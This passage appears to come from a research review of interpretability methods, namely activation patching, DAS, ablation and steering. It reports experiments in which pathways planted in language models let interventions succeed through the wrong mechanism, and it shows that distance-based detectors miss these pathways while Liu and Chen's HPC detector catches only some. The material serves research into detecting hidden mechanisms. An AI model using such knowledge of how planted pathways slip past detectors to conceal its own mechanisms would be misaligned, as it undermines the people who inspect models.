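Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in all. In the models with planted pathways, the task was either to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", or to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. They took the interventions that produced the intended answer and tested which detectors could identify those that had succeeded only because of a planted pathway. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success of this kind than to a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

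| Detector | Type of pathway | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | All | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | Visible in single neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | Unusual only in combination | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural combinations first | Unusual only in combination | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

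The first row covers two measures of distance from natural activations at the intervention site. On the gender task, both scored below 0.5 for every model and every type of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. The toy network showed the same pattern, with distances of 2.45 for the misleading patch and 2.83 for the patch along h₃.

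Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, whereas genuine successes often need a larger change. Success is then a collider, because both the size of the change and the hidden pathway contribute to it. Among successes, small changes are therefore more likely to have involved a hidden pathway. The strength of this pattern in real models would depend on the strength of their hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen chose the strength of the planted ones.

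Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the intervention. It repeats the run while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

HPC = max(0, lost margin) / typical natural margin

The margin is the difference between the scores of the two answers. If the typical margin is 4, and an intervention's margin falls from 6 to 1 when the neurons have to stay within range, HPC is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. HPC is zero for harmless changes that don't affect later layers.

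This detector scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway made individual neurons unusually active. High scores are expected here, because the detector tests for exactly this kind of activity, and Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. The pathways that are harder to detect spread their signal over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural. Moving the later activations towards natural combinations before applying the limits helped on most tasks, but not on the gender task in GPT-2 (0.57) or Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

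DAS learned to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with a pathway visible in single neurons, the pathway supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes, depending on the model. This is unsurprising, since the training rewards any change that produces the intended answer. They also barred DAS from using the direction it had learned in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8–26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways.

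### What unmodified models showed

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen also ran interventions on the four models without planted pathways, adding indirect object identification as a third task for three of them. They counted the successes in which unusual activity in single neurons supplied more than a typical natural margin (HPC above 1). For patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in every model and task.

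Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the original DAS direction and one main direction of variation excluded, none of its 2,232 successes depended on unusual activity. Liu and Chen consider this consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information can extend over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task did depend on unusual activity. Liu and Chen can't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right one, and later layers may have compensated when the detector limited the neurons.

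The threshold behind the low figures can also miss cases. In tests with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons had unusual activations, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual. These experiments also don't settle the dispute about MLP layers, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had already considered less prone to the problem.

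Some studies now routinely check for unnatural activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked where a language model stores its confidence in an answer. Changing the activations at the line break after the answer altered the model's reported confidence, while changing them one position later did not. They found that the interventions moved the activations no further than natural differences between prompts do, and by similar amounts at both positions. Given Liu and Chen's results, the small distance is weak reassurance. The comparison between positions is better evidence, because general disruption from unusual activations should have affected both, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts only at the first position.

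### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train DAS to produce more natural activations. Suppose a swap should leave the model with variable u equal to 1 and variable w equal to 3. They collect natural activations for which both are true, average them to get a target h*, and add a penalty for missing it:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without reducing the share of swaps that gave the predicted output. In a simulation with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, compared with training on the outputs alone. Accuracy was 99.9% and 99.7% respectively. The practical benefit appeared on classes outside the training set. Across 30 learned maps, the distance during training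 accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes, and shorter distances went with higher accuracy.

The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates hidden pathways. The penalty's target can also be unnatural. In their three-unit example, the average of the two natural class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This average sets all three units to zero, so the network assigns it to class B.

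Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. In GPT-2, on the gender task, this reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways visible in single neurons from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty can therefore steer DAS towards the natural mechanism only if DAS can reach it.

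### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Researchers often use ablation to find out what a component contributes: they replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Suppose an activation h is 4 in half of all natural runs and 6 in the other half, and another activation always equals h.

| Replacement for h | Value | Does the value occur naturally? | Does the combination? |
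|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No | No |
| Mean | 5 | No | No |
| Resampled from another run | 4 or 6 | Yes | Half the time |
| Optimal constant | Depends on the network | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Zero is the furthest from the natural values here, though it may be ordinary for a neuron that is usually inactive. The mean is closer, but it can still fall in a gap between natural values, as the average of class A did. An optimal ablation uses the constant that disturbs the output least. If the output is h² and we minimise the squared error, the best constant is √26, or about 5.1. This avoids attributing damage from a badly chosen constant to the component, but it doesn't make the state natural.

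Resampling guarantees that each value is natural on its own, but its combination with the rest of the network's activations may not be. This explains why Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing, which uses resampling, as keeping tests on the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately leave that distribution. We could resample only from runs in which the other activation matches, but here h would then never change. Conditional permutation of inputs has the same limitation.

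### Changing the input instead

Another option is to look for an input that produces the desired change instead of editing the activations directly. *The Tangled Web They Weave* does this with "coherent counterfactual ablations". The method changes the input step by step so that a chosen group of neurons becomes less active, and runs the unchanged network at each step. Every resulting set of activations therefore comes from an input, which is usually not true when the neurons are set to zero directly. So far the method has been applied only to very small networks that classify points in the plane by quadrant.

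Changing the input to suppress one neuron gives up the main advantage of intervening inside the network, because it changes other neurons too. In the network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x and Ŷ = h₂, lowering x suppresses h₁ and lowers Ŷ, even though h₁ has no effect on Ŷ. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, some of the strongest links run from neurons in the second layer back to neurons in the first, which can't be effects in the computation graph. The method shows which neurons change together along a path of possible inputs, but not what each one does.

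A state that some input can produce may also be unnatural, because that input may never occur. Moving a point is safe enough when inputs cover the whole plane, but most combinations of pixels don't look like a photograph of anything.

### Results for a stated set of interventions

No replacement is right for every purpose, so a score from an intervention experiment depends on which interventions the researcher ran. Asiaee writes every such score as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. He took a network that reads handwritten digits, simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and tested whether it still gave the same answers as the original when he swapped activations between images. He included each of the 256 neurons in the swap with probability p.

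| Method of simplification | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge neurons using fitted linear functions | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

About 26 neurons change in each test with p = 0.1, and about 128 with p = 0.5. An even mixture of two images' activations is probably much less natural than a slight change to one image's activations. Neither column is the true score, and Asiaee recommends reporting several intervention distributions. At p = 0.5, two measures of agreement gave 67.4% and 57.8% for the same setting, a larger gap than sampling error could explain. Choosing a corrupted prompt for activation patching is a similar decision, and interaction effects tend to be larger when that prompt moves the activations further.

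Sometimes we can draw conclusions about interventions that nobody has run. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the observed data. They repeatedly run an intervention on which the candidates disagree and discard those that predicted the wrong result. If the true explanation was in the original set, then once the remaining candidates agree on every intervention in a stated family, they must all predict the results of those interventions correctly.

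They tested this on images of three coloured digits, in which the colour always matched the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after an edit to a single digit, 26% of the networks' outputs differed from the labels based on its shape. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what a network responded to within the chosen family.

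The proviso matters because when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue a false certificate with no sign of a problem. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. The guarantee also does not cover interventions outside the family, such as larger edits.

### When the aim is only to steer the model

Liu and Chen accept that unnatural activations may not be a problem if the claim is only that changing some activations is enough to control a model's behaviour. If adding a vector makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests, it works whether it acts through the chatbot's normal refusal mechanism or through a pathway that no prompt has ever activated. People will use the chatbot with the vector added, so the altered activations are the ones that matter.

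Makelov and colleagues' research on editing facts shows where this defence applies. A small change to one layer's weights can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Earlier researchers were surprised to find that such edits work about equally well whether or not the layer seems to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can succeed by using a dormant pathway. This helps someone who only wants to change the answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

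Even for steering, a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. In Grant and colleagues' extended example, the patch produced class A until the context signal passed 0.75, and then produced class C. The user could not have predicted this from the network's natural behaviour, because unpatched activations don't switch at that point. A developer who plans to steer a deployed model doesn't need natural activations, but does need to test the steered model, not only the original, across the prompts it will receive, including long conversations and unusual requests.
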